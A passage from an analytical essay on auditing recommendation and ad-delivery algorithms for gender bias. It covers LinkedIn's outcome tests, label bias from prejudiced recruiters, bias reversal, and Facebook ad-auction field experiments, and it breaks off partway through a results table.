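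Someone who prefers equalized odds could reply that fairness should mean giving everyone who would accept the same chance of a high score, which this algorithm does. The examples can't settle that disagreement. Yu and Saint-Jacques start from the principle of equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates, and say they aren't trying to decide between it and other ideas of fairness.

### The InstaJob audit

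When Yu and Saint-Jacques applied the test to an old version of InstaJob, men had better outcomes than women with similar scores, both just above the threshold and at higher scores. The algorithm was therefore underrating men relative to women, and some men who got no notification were probably better qualified, by the algorithm's objective, than some women who got one.

They then simulated a correction:

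1. Use the regressions to predict a new outcome for each pairing of a member and a job, taking gender into account.
2. For pairings below the threshold, where there are no recorded outcomes, borrow the estimates from the band just above it.
3. For each job, give the same number of notifications as before to the members with the highest new predictions.
4. Compare the number of notifications for each gender, and the total value of the objective, with the original figures.

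The correction moved notifications from women to men and to members of unknown gender. LinkedIn didn't send the reallocated notifications as part of this exercise, but the total value of the objective was predicted to rise by almost 1%. The predicted rise is small partly because only people near the threshold gain or lose a notification, and they are the least likely of those notified to apply or to get a recruiter's attention.

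Removing what Yu and Saint-Jacques call algorithmic bias would thus have meant fewer notifications for women. If women were already getting fewer than men, the correction would have widened that gap. The paper doesn't give the numbers needed to check whether they were. LinkedIn redacted the size of the shift in notifications and the values on the outcome charts, so the 1% is almost the only magnitude reported. The published results show the direction of the error, but not enough to calculate the algorithm's share of any gap in notifications.

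The published results also combine applications and recruiters' responses into one outcome. Men may have applied more often than women with the same score, or recruiters may have responded to them more often. If recruiters responded more often partly because of prejudice, the test would still count those responses as evidence that the men were better qualified.

### People You May Know

Yu and Saint-Jacques found the opposite for an old version of People You May Know. Women had better outcomes than men with similar scores, so the algorithm was underrating women. The objective combined whether a viewer sent a connection request, whether the candidate accepted it and how much the two interacted afterwards, in a formula that LinkedIn keeps secret.

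To measure the effect, the researchers used corrected predictions to re-rank the candidates whom viewers had seen, and calculated how each group's average position changed. If the algorithm had underrated women, the correction should have moved them up the list. But the paper reports that men moved up and that women and members of unknown gender moved down, and still calls this consistent with its finding that the algorithm had underrated the latter two groups. The most likely explanation for this contradiction is a wording mistake, since a higher rank number means a lower place in the list. However, LinkedIn redacted the changes in rank, so readers can't check this. The finding that women did better at the same score is better supported, because the charts and the text agree on it.

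The two audits give good reason not to infer the direction of an algorithm's bias from the direction of inequality in society. Both algorithms came from the same company and learned from data on many of the same members, but one overrated women and the other underrated them. Yu and Saint-Jacques deliberately measure only the bias that appears in the scores, not its causes.

### When the auditor sees only the order

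These audits require scores that are comparable across lists. Some ranking algorithms produce scores that are comparable only within a single list, and outside auditors may see no scores at all. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) develops a version of the test that needs only each candidate's position, gender and outcome.

They call a ranker, whether a person or an algorithm, unbiased if it orders candidates to maximise

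$$E\left[\sum_r w_r Y_{(r)}\right],$$

where $Y_{(r)}$ is the outcome of the candidate in position $r$ and the weights $w_r$ get smaller further down the list. In one standard version, the weight is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The way to maximise this sum is to put candidates in order of expected outcome, whatever their gender.

It follows that an auditor shouldn't be able to improve the total by a simple rule such as "whenever a woman is first and a man second, swap them". Suppose that in such lists the women's average outcome is 0.10 and the men's is 0.12. Swapping them would raise the weighted total by (1 − 0.63) × 0.02, or about 0.007 per list. An unbiased ranker would have left no such gain available. In general, for any position $a$ above position $b$ and any arrangement of genders $g$,

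$$E[Y_{(a)}-Y_{(b)}\mid G=g]\ge 0.$$

If this holds for every pair of neighbours, it holds for every other pair too, so auditors need only compare adjacent positions. Even so, a list of 30 people has over a billion possible arrangements of two genders. Roth and colleagues therefore consider only the genders of the two people being compared, which may make the test slightly less sensitive.

They tried the test on InstaJob, which doesn't produce ranked lists, so for each of about 193,000 jobs they used the scores to rank the top 11 candidates among those who had received a notification. This gave ten pairs of neighbours per job. When a woman was directly above a man, the man had the better average outcome at all ten positions, and 8 of the 10 differences were individually significant. The joint p-value for these pairs was 0.00042, meaning that differences this large would be very unlikely if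 women in the higher position did at least as well. When a man was directly above a woman, the man also did better, as expected of the higher-ranked candidate. Testing every kind of pair together gave a weaker p-value of 0.028, because the other pairs contained no violations of the expected order.

Roth and colleagues chose InstaJob because they also had its scores and could check the new ranked-list test against them. The scores confirmed that men did better than women at the same score. This agreement is good evidence that the test works, but the study adds little to the case that InstaJob was biased, because it examines the same algorithm as the other audit and the two studies have two authors in common.

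Real lists also pose a problem that InstaJob did not. People click more on whatever comes first, so a candidate may do better just because they are ranked higher. Suppose being first instead of second raises anyone's outcomes by 20%, and women in first place average 0.11 while men in second place average 0.10. The women seem to deserve their place, but the men would have averaged 0.12 in first. An auditor can correct for this by multiplying the lower candidate's outcome by 1.2, but has to know that figure, for example from an experiment that shuffles the order.

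Passing the ranked-list test is weak evidence of fairness. An auditor doesn't know which adjacent candidates were nearly tied, so the comparison includes many pairs in which the higher candidate was clearly better. If women ranked directly above men are usually better by 0.03, an algorithm could add 0.01 to every woman's score and the women in the higher position might still do better on average. Roth and colleagues prove that whenever the data satisfy all the test's inequalities, some set of unobserved facts about the candidates would make the ranking unbiased. The problem shrinks as the number of candidates grows, because neighbours in a long list tend to be closer in quality.

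### Finding and fixing an error in People Also Viewed

In LinkedIn's 2023 paper, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe how they tried to find out why "People Also Viewed" underrated women and to correct its scores. The feature was the company's second-largest source of profile views.

A shortage of data on women didn't seem to explain it, since women made up about 45% of the people recommended, excluding those whose gender was unknown or not binary. The team also found no feature that lacked a good reason to be in the model. They then used a decision tree, which repeatedly splits data into groups, to find the kinds of recommendation with the largest errors. Gender was among the most important splits, which the team took as a sign that they might have to use gender directly to fix the scores.

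They first tried adding a large set of standard LinkedIn features, hoping that some would capture whatever the model was missing about women, but this reduced the calibration gap only from 13.3% to 13.1%. Choosing the features more carefully helped a little more. Even adding gender as a feature left a gap of 2.8%. Adjusting the finished scores separately for women and men closed the gap, and also slightly improved the model's ability to rank successful recommendations above unsuccessful ones.

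The live test also narrowed the gap. Because more visibility can bring more harassment, the team checked how women responded to the attention. Their reports of unwanted connection requests barely changed, from 4.7 to 4.6 per 100,000. Women also accepted more of the requests they received, which the team counted as a good sign.

The paper's appendix shows that men's acceptance rate also rose, from 21.9% to 25.1%. This is proportionally almost as much as women's, so the rise in acceptance is less informative about women in particular. Men's reports of unwanted requests rose from 8.3 to 9.2 per 100,000, but the tables have no margins of error, and reports are so rare that this increase may be due to chance. The best evidence for the correction is still the narrower calibration gap and the 2% rise in actions on recommended profiles.

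### Can marginal outcomes mislead?

*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* calls identifying the marginal person the main hurdle in studies of human decision-makers. Researchers studying bail, for instance, have relied on courts assigning cases to strict and lenient judges almost at random. A platform can instead look up who scored just above the threshold.

Canay and colleagues show that even perfectly measured marginal outcomes can give the wrong answer if decisions depend on other things that the auditor can't see. For example, a recruiter might contact local candidates who have at least a 10% chance of succeeding but require 30% from anyone who would have to relocate, with the same rule for women and men. If 70% of the marginal women and 30% of the marginal men would have to relocate, the marginal women succeed 24% of the time and the marginal men 16%. An auditor would wrongly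 conclude that the recruiter is biased against women.

This can happen even if the same share of women and men in the whole pool would have to relocate, as long as the shares differ among those near the bar. Canay and colleagues prove that the test can then find bias where there is none, miss real bias, or get the direction of the bias wrong. The test is valid if the decision-maker uses a single bar for each group, regardless of anything hidden from the auditor.

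InstaJob can fail this condition even though it uses one threshold for everyone, because it applies that threshold to predictions, while the condition concerns people's true expected outcomes. Suppose its predictions are too low for all nurses, and most nurses are women. Women at the threshold will then do better on average than men, although the algorithm treats a female nurse the same as a male one.

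Yu and Saint-Jacques would still call this bias against women, which is reasonable because the error causes women to lose opportunities. Hull's interpretation of the test in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* fits this case. He argues that the test can reject the claim that a decision-maker ranks people by an accurate prediction of the outcome the decision is supposed to serve. That is useful to know about an algorithm, even though it doesn't show that gender itself caused the error. The cause matters for the remedy because engineers could fix the predictions for nurses without using anyone's gender.

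Errors can also cancel out. An algorithm that underrates female engineers and overrates female nurses might look calibrated for women as a whole. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that their measure averages over the population and gives no insight into smaller groups, which is partly why they used the decision tree.

Outcome tests can also mislead when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021), in *Outcome Tests for Policies*, consider an organisation that commits to a rule, such as an algorithm for screening CVs, knowing that people will take it into account when they decide whether to acquire a skill. The best threshold then depends on how strongly each group responds as well as on how marginal candidates perform. If a lower threshold would encourage many more women to train but make little difference to men, an unprejudiced organisation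 might set a lower threshold for women. The marginal women would then perform worse than the marginal men, and an auditor would infer bias in favour of women.

Lee and colleagues derive a corrected test, but it requires estimating how each group's behaviour would change if the threshold moved, which is hard. Their objection probably matters little for InstaJob, because it uses one threshold for women and men and members never see their scores. The objection would matter more for a published hiring rule that applicants could prepare for.

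### Testing without the scores

An outside auditor or regulator may have only totals, such as how many women and men got a notification and how many of them applied. They can then compare only averages, so the problem of infra-marginality arises again.

One response is to estimate the hidden distributions. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) introduced the threshold test, a statistical model that jointly estimates each group's bar and distribution of qualification. Gaebler and Goel (2025) object in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone can't determine the estimates.

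The proposed robust outcome test is much simpler. An auditor concludes that a group faces a higher bar only if its members are selected less often and also do better once selected. Suppose the bar for women is no higher than the bar for men. If women are generally less qualified, the women selected won't do better on average than the men selected. If women are generally better qualified, they will be selected at least as often. Either way, women can't both be selected less often and do better once selected, so if an auditor sees both, the bar for women must be higher.

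The argument assumes that one group is "generally better qualified", meaning that as qualification rises, the proportion of women among people at that level only rises or only falls. Gaebler and Goel checked this assumption with data on lending, reoffending, police searches and law students' bar exams, and found that it was approximately true. In simulations built from those data, the robust test was almost always right when it gave a result. The ordinary test on averages often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-makers favoured.

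The assumption can fail if one group is much easier to predict than the other, as could happen on a platform that has detailed records on men and sparse ones on women.

Gaebler and Goel also applied the new test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022. Here, discrimination means searching people from one group on weaker evidence, so the signs are that police search them more often but find something in a smaller share of searches. They found this pattern for Black people in 33 agencies and for Hispanic people in 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given earlier research. But nobody knows which agencies actually discriminated, so the simulations are stronger evidence for the new test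 than the police data are.

This work's definition of discrimination also covers algorithms. Gaebler and Goel point out that a bank effectively uses a double standard when it applies one threshold to scores that underrate a group, whether or not anyone intends to. By that reasoning, the old InstaJob held men to a higher standard than women.

The robust test is simple, but it often gives no answer. In the toy hiring example, the employer hires three times as many people from group X as from group O, and the X hires also do better. The hiring rates and the outcomes suggest opposite biases, so the test is inconclusive, as it should be for a fair employer. The test would also be inconclusive in the earlier worked example, in which women got fewer notifications than men and had a lower average outcome (0.29 against 0.38). Either an accurate algorithm or one that underrates women could produce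 that pattern, and only the outcomes of people near the threshold could show which it was. Even a clear result shows only the direction of the bias, not how much of a gender gap the algorithm caused.

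## What those tests miss when users' actions are themselves biased

An outcome test uses the recorded outcome to measure how qualified a candidate was. On a platform, that outcome is often another user's action, such as a recruiter's response to an application. If recruiters respond less often to women than to equally suitable men, the records will understate women's suitability. An algorithm can then learn the recruiters' prejudice and still pass the test, because the auditor compares its scores with responses from the same recruiters.

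This is label bias, which arises when the recorded outcome reflects prejudice or unequal conditions as well as suitability. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, trace it to the use of a stand-in label when nobody can observe the outcome of interest. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that calibration and many other fairness measures implicitly assume that the labels are right. Papers on these measures often acknowledge that labels might be biased, but they rarely measure the bias.

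### Recruiters who discount women

Suppose 300 women and 300 men could get a notification about a job, and everyone who gets one applies. A person's suitability is the chance that an unprejudiced recruiter would respond to them. Each gender has 100 people at each of three levels of suitability. Recruiters respond to men according to their suitability, but respond to women a quarter less often than to equally suitable men.

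| Suitability | Men's recorded outcome | Women's recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If an algorithm predicts these responses accurately, using gender or proxies for it, each person's score will equal their recorded outcome. With a threshold of 0.6, it notifies two thirds of the men and one third of the women. The marginal men have a suitability of 0.6 and the marginal women 0.8, but the algorithm passes the outcome test because recruiters respond to 60% of both marginal groups.

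An algorithm that scores suitability alone notifies two thirds of each group. Recruiters then respond to 60% of the marginal men and 45% of the marginal women, so the algorithm counts as biased against men under the test. If engineers corrected its scores and kept the threshold at 0.6, women with a suitability of 0.6 would no longer be notified.

A model with no information about gender fails in the same direction. It learns the average response rate at each level of suitability, which is 0.525 for candidates with a suitability of 0.6 and 0.70 for those with 0.8, so it notifies only the top third of each group. Recruiters respond to 80% of those men and 60% of those women. When recruiters behave this way, an otherwise accurate algorithm can pass only by learning the full discount they apply to women.

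A discount of a quarter is large but plausible. The Swiss study of recruiters' searches found a 7% gap in male-dominated occupations. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, based on 36,880 applications sent to American employers, found bigger gaps in management jobs. Callbacks there were 18% to 28% lower for white women, Black women, Black men and Hispanic men than for otherwise identical white men.

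### Other readings of the InstaJob result

In the InstaJob audit, men had better outcomes than women with similar scores, and Yu and Saint-Jacques concluded that the algorithm underrated men. Relative to its objective, it did. But the published data fit at least three explanations of why. (This is an inference from how the label works. Neither InstaJob study tested it.)

Take α as 0.4 again, and suppose men near the threshold apply 16% of the time and get a recruiter's attention for 37.5% of their applications. Their average outcome is 0.10. Women's average could fall to about 0.088 in any of these ways:

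- **Recruiters' prejudice.** Women apply just as often, but recruiters give attention to only 25% of their applications.
- **Women's reluctance.** Recruiters treat women's applications the same as men's, but suitable women apply only 14% of the time.
- **A real scoring error.** The algorithm overlooks something that makes these jobs a worse match for the women it selects, such as a long commute, so fewer of them apply.

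LinkedIn could narrow this down by reporting applications and recruiters' attention separately. But if fewer women applied, those figures wouldn't show whether women were holding back or the job was wrong for them. The two human biases can also hide each other. If only the strongest women apply, recruiters may respond to women as often as to men while holding women to a higher standard.

The ranked-list study doesn't solve this problem because it uses the same outcome. Roth and colleagues note that biased training data can make an algorithm behave as if it penalised a group. Their test can detect this if the audit's outcomes are free of the same bias. But if the same recruiters produce both the training data and the audit's outcomes, the penalty looks like accurate prediction.

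The explanation matters because the simulated correction took notifications away from women. If the cause was a scoring error, those notifications were going to the wrong people, but if the cause was prejudice or reluctance, the correction would have made the algorithm reproduce users' bias more completely.

### Judging an algorithm by the objective it has

Yu and Saint-Jacques anticipate part of this objection. They argue that an algorithm should be judged only on its own objective, since groups may differ on any other outcome simply because nobody designed the algorithm to predict it. They leave the fairness of the objective itself to future research.

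This seems right as a rule for finding engineering faults. It's a weaker basis for deciding what the platform added, because the platform chooses the objective. InstaJob's α sets how much a recruiter's attention counts. If recruiters' prejudice is the whole explanation in the illustration above, women's average outcome is 12% below men's when α is 0.4. It would be 26% below at 0.1 and 3% below at 0.8. If women's reluctance is the whole explanation, the gap is 12.5% whatever the α. An accurate algorithm would learn whichever gap LinkedIn's choice of α produced, and it would always pass the outcome test.

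The reply is also hard to reconcile with Yu and Saint-Jacques's aim of measuring only what the algorithm adds. When the algorithm in the recruiter example scores suitability alone, 105 women and 140 men get a response, a ratio of 0.75, which is exactly the recruiters' discount. When it predicts responses accurately, 60 women and 140 men get one, a ratio of 0.43. The recruiters are equally prejudiced in both cases. In the second, their prejudice harms women twice, first through missing notifications and then through missing responses, yet the outcome test attributes none of the extra loss to the algorithm.

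One argument for the accurate algorithm is that it wastes less of people's time, since 67% of its notifications lead to a response, compared with 61% for the other. But this advantage also shows why Becker's logic doesn't apply here. His test works because an employer who indulges a prejudice gets worse results, whereas a platform that measures its results by users' prejudiced responses gets better results by accommodating those prejudices.

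### Quick choices and considered ones

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that the amount of prejudice in users' actions depends on how they make their choices. Snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions may pick up biases that users would reject on reflection.

In their first experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly attached names that signalled race and gender, so the films' appeal couldn't explain any effect of the names. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, and others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, from a base of about 18%. For unhurried participants,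 the difference was 1.4 points and only marginally significant.

Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same new users. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about 1 place higher for the other algorithm.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. Participants' preference for their own group was below one percentage point in both conditions and not statistically significant, but the algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 and 1.9 places higher. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm averaging away the noise in individual choices, and to the ranking turning small differences in predicted clicks into whole places. That could well be right, but an algorithm would magnify a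 chance pattern in its training data in the same way, so the first experiment is better evidence.

They also audited Facebook from outside. Among 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by other friends. An audit of 200 users in India, with religion in place of race, found a similar gap. Facebook's friend suggestions, which users said they considered more carefully, showed no detectable difference in either country. The audits are consistent with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of speed because the two features differ in many other ways. None of this work isolates the effect of gender, since the film experiments combined it with race.

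The user bias in a platform's data may depend partly on the platform itself, because its design affects how rushed users are and it chooses which of their actions to record. If it counts a recruiter's glance at an application as attention, that label may reflect more prejudice than one based on interview invitations.

### When biased decisions don't produce biased predictions

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that prejudice in the records can help the group it originally hurt.

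Suppose a manager interviews women and men whose CVs look identical. Within each gender, equal numbers of candidates have a 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 chance of doing the job well, and only the interview reveals each candidate's chance. The manager hires men whose chance is at least 0.5, but women only if theirs is at least 0.7. An algorithm then learns from records that contain the candidates' CVs and gender, but nothing from the interviews. Its predictions depend on the label, which is the outcome it is trained to predict.

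| What the algorithm predicts | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, learned only from people hired | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Whether the manager hires the person | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Hired and performed well, counting everyone not hired as 0 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The algorithm trained on performance favours women, because women had to be better than men to be hired. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The algorithm's predictions are too high for both genders, since the true average is 0.6, but the manager's prejudice makes the overestimate larger for women. An algorithm trained on either of the other labels reproduces the manager's prejudice.

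The researchers confirmed the pattern with data on police searches in New York, deleting some searches to simulate different degrees of bias against Black people. As the simulated bias grew, an algorithm that predicted whether a search would find contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while one that predicted whether the police would search someone put more of them there. Because the researchers simulated the bias, this shows that the mechanism works with realistic records, but not how often it occurs.

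Bias reversal requires that the decision-maker act on information missing from the records and that the outcome be free of prejudice. The algorithm must also be able to tell the groups apart, at least through proxies, or the effect can go either way. InstaJob doesn't meet the condition on outcomes, because part of its label is a recruiter's decision. If recruiters held women to a higher standard, an accurate version of InstaJob would reproduce that double standard.

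### Discrimination from earlier decisions

A recruiter who treats identical applications alike can still pass on someone else's discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, distinguish direct from systemic discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker sees about them is the same. Systemic discrimination is the part of a gap between groups that arises because direct discrimination elsewhere has already changed what the decision-maker sees or what people are able to do.

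One of their experiments used recommendation letters. They put male or female names on fictitious CVs and had a language model write a letter for each, which produced the gendered differences in wording that earlier research had found in real letters. Hiring managers then assessed three sets of applications:

- men's names with letters written for men;
- women's names with the same letters;
- women's names with letters written for women.

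Managers assigned the first set wages 21% higher than the last and were substantially more likely to hire from it. When the letters were the same, the gaps between men's and women's names became insignificant, so nearly all the discrimination came from the letters. The experiment measures how managers react to such wording, not how many real referees use it.

Yu and Saint-Jacques suggest drawing recruiters' attention away from names and towards experience, but this would do little about a gap like this one. It could even backfire if experience reflects past discrimination. In a second experiment, Bohren and colleagues sent out applications with distinctively Black or white names for jobs in the car trade. Among applicants with no experience, the callback rate was 13 percentage points higher for white names. One previous job raised the callback rate by 10 points. Among experienced applicants,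 direct discrimination was only 4 points. But Black applicants had had less chance to gain experience, and this accounted for roughly half of the total discrimination at the later stage.

Measuring total discrimination means comparing equally qualified people, and in an earlier version of their work, Bohren and colleagues insist that researchers define "equally qualified." Yu and Saint-Jacques define it as having the same expected value of the objective, and by that standard the accurate algorithm in the recruiter example treats equally qualified people equally. But if equally qualified means equally suitable, the algorithm treats them unequally, because it notifies a man with a suitability of 0.6 and not a woman with the same suitability.

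### Partial remedies

Collecting more data on women may not help. In experiments on several datasets, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that adding people from a disadvantaged group can make an algorithm less fair if their labels are biased. Even with fairly weak label bias, leaving the group out altogether sometimes worked better.

A platform can instead change the objective. If InstaJob predicted only applications, recruiters' prejudice would no longer affect the label, but women's reluctance to apply still would. If it predicted only how recruiters respond to applicants, the reverse would be true. Either change assumes that the remaining action is unbiased, or at least reflects preferences the platform is willing to follow.

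Agan and colleagues suggest a subtler change: a platform could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, learn where their clicks differ from their answers, and adjust everyone's rankings accordingly. The platform wouldn't need to specify in advance which groups might suffer. The method assumes that people's stated preferences are sincere and less prejudiced than their clicks, so it wouldn't correct for a recruiter who prefers men even after reflection.

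Another option is to use outcomes further from the biased decision, such as how well people do after being hired. This assumes that equally suitable women and men get the same later outcomes. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) states a similar assumption when it checks a medical algorithm's scores against alternatives such as length of hospital stay. The assumption is doubtful in employment. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) notes that performance reviews are often discriminatory themselves, and whether someone stays in a job may depend on how colleagues treat them. Later outcomes also exist only for people who were hired, so using them reintroduces the selection that causes bias reversal.

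If researchers know the size of the bias, they can correct the labels directly. In the recruiter example, dividing women's recorded outcomes by 0.75 restores their true suitability. But Mikhaeil and colleagues stress that such corrections need strong prior knowledge of the errors in the labels. Using the Swiss figure of 7% would raise the middle group of women from 0.45 to only 0.48, still too low for a notification, while using 28%, the top of the American range, would raise them to 0.63, which is high enough. When nobody knows the right figure, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions to see how much the predictions change.

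Randomised exposure can fill in missing outcomes, but it doesn't remove users' prejudice from them. A platform can find out how people below the threshold would respond by notifying a random sample of them. The results apply more widely only if users respond to these recommendations as they would to ordinary ones. Even then, recruiters would respond to a randomly chosen woman a quarter less often than to an equally suitable man.

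Randomising the applicant's apparent gender can at least measure that prejudice. Experiments that randomly assign applicants' characteristics avoid the problem that different people apply for different jobs at different rates (Galos and Coppock, 2023). On InstaJob, such an experiment could estimate the recruiters' discount without interference from women's reluctance to apply, but it would not show how much of the discount the algorithm had already learned.

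## Field experiments with job adverts

Outcome tests require a platform's records, which outsiders rarely get, but anyone can buy an advert. In the experiments that follow, researchers registered as ordinary advertisers, placed an advert about jobs, asked the platform to show it to both women and men, and read the platform's report on who saw it. Since the targeting was neutral, any skew in the audience must have arisen after the targeting was set.

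The method measures the opportunity directly, so a recruiter's prejudice can't distort the count. However, the auditor never sees a score and has to work out the cause of a skew by ruling out alternatives.

### How an auction can produce a skew

When a Facebook user opens a page with room for an advert, the company runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The advert with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

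$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}.$$

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click and the quality score plays no part. Facebook predicts that a certain man has a 1.2% chance of clicking and a certain woman a 1.0% chance, so the advert is worth 1.2 cents in his auction and 1.0 cents in hers. If the best rival advert is worth 1.1 cents in both, only the man sees the job advert. Now suppose Facebook predicts 1.2% for both, but a cosmetics company's bid raises the value of the best rival advert to 1.5 cents in the woman's auction. Again, only the man sees the job advert. The employer's report looks the same in both cases, although the platform's prediction caused the first skew and a competitor's bid caused the second.

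A job advert may also reach more men than women for other reasons. More men may be online while it runs. Men may click on it more in the first few hours, leading the system to show it to more men. The advertiser's choice of goal can also matter. If the goal is "reach", Facebook tries to show the advert to as many people as possible, while for "conversion" it tries to find people who are likely to act on it.

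### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a Facebook advert in 191 countries offering "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), aimed at women and men aged 18 or over. Men saw it 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million times, a 28% higher total for men. The gap was widest among people aged 25 to 44.

Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131% on average), which suggests that lower interest among women doesn't explain why fewer of them saw it. This evidence is limited because the algorithm chose who saw the advert. If it picked only the keenest women, they could click more often than the men even if women in general were less interested. However, a small survey also gave no clear sign of lower interest among women. Lambrecht and Tucker asked 152 Americans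 how likely they would be to click, and found no significant difference between women and men.

A shortage of women on Facebook doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since women were 59% of active users worldwide. They held only 44% of profiles, though, which matches their share of the advert's impressions. The share of active users is the better guide to who could have seen the advert, but neither figure is an exact baseline, because the campaign stopped after several thousand viewers in each country, regardless of the country's size.

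Lambrecht and Tucker also tested whether the algorithm had absorbed local prejudice. The gap in the number of people reached did not vary significantly with World Bank measures of women's employment, schooling or equality. But each measure was missing for more than half the countries, so this test could easily have missed a real pattern. The results for impressions were mixed, with a larger gap in countries where more women work and a smaller one in countries with more female secondary education.

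The remaining explanation was price. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), competition among advertisers who target women raises the price of winning an auction to reach them. Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers for each group. These were about 5 cents higher for women on average, and 10 to 12 cents higher for women aged 25 to 44 than for men of the same age. Data from an online retailer suggest why advertisers would pay more. Women who clicked on its adverts were more likely than men who clicked to put something in their shopping basket.

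The careers advert cost almost exactly the same per click for women and men, about 12 cents. This is consistent with the explanation, because the advertiser set the same maximum bid for everyone and may have lost the more expensive auctions.

The click rates fit this account. Women clicked on the advert more often than men when they saw it, and if they were at least as available to see it, they were shown it at a lower rate. Under Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test, this combination would suggest that the advert had to meet a higher threshold to be shown to women. Stronger rival bids create such a threshold, because an advert then needs a higher predicted click rate to win.

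A job advert in science can reach fewer women than men even if nobody is prejudiced about women and science and every prediction is accurate. Firms selling household goods make women more expensive to reach, so an algorithm that looks for cheap clicks shows the advert to more men. Correcting the algorithm's scores wouldn't narrow this gap. If only errors against the objective count as algorithmic bias, the algorithm's share of the gap is zero. Its share could be much larger if the baseline is a newspaper advert, which costs the same whoever reads it.

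Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price only suggestive because they couldn't see the auctions. Smaller American campaigns on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram also reached more men than women. On Instagram, women got about 14% of impressions, but men clicked more than twice as often as women, so price may not have been the only cause.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran the same Facebook advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changed nothing else. Men made up over 55% of the audience with very low budgets and under 45% with high budgets, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

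### Images that only the software could see

To separate the effect of the platform's predictions from the effect of price, Ali and colleagues ran different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The adverts competed with the same advertisers for the same people online, so any difference between the audiences they reached had to come from their content. A bodybuilding advert reached an audience that was more than 75% men, and a cosmetics advert reached one that was more than 90% women.

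The skew was there from the start, which suggests that it wasn't the system's response to men clicking on the bodybuilding advert early on. When the researchers swapped the two adverts' images after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often women or men clicked.

One test used almost transparent images. The researchers took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture. The adverts all had the same text and link, and the researchers ran five blank images for comparison.

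When the ads targeted all American adults on Facebook, men made up about 58% of the people who saw the "male" images and about 44% of those who saw the "female" ones. In a smaller target audience, the figures were 43% and 39%. The transparent copies produced about the same skew as the visible originals. Viewers can't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have analysed the files and predicted who would be interested.

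This rules out users' reactions to these particular adverts as the cause, but not their reactions to earlier ones, from which Facebook presumably learned what women and men tend to click on.

Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different images, to one audience in North Carolina. Over 90% of the people reached by the lumber adverts were men, while 85% of those reached by the supermarket cashier adverts were women. Competition can't explain the difference, since the adverts ran side by side. The researchers warn that the results for their own adverts may not hold for every lumber company's.

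### Similar jobs with different workforces

A large difference in gender mix between the audiences for lumberjack and cashier adverts is weak evidence that the algorithm did anything beyond matching people to suitable work. If nine in ten trained mechanics are men, an algorithm that ignored gender and showed a mechanic's job to randomly chosen trained mechanics would reach an audience that was 90% men. Women and men may also differ in how much they want a particular job. Comparing adverts for two occupations doesn't separate these differences in training and interest from any stereotype in the software.

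Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for qualifications by advertising pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but workforces with different gender balances. Someone who can deliver pizza for Domino's can generally deliver groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If an algorithm considers only qualifications, the two adverts should reach about the same proportion of women.

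In February 2021 the researchers ran three such pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn. They built their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with roughly equal numbers of women and men. LinkedIn doesn't tell advertisers the gender of viewers, but it reports their county. The researchers therefore uploaded only men from half the state's counties and only women from the other half, so that a viewer's county revealed their gender. In some trials they swapped the two halves.

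They tested each pair on three separate audiences. The table shows how many of the three trials found a statistically significant difference between the two adverts.

| Pair of employers | Women in the existing workforces | Facebook, "conversion" | Facebook, "reach" | LinkedIn, "job applicants" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's and Instacart (drivers) | 2% and over 50% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
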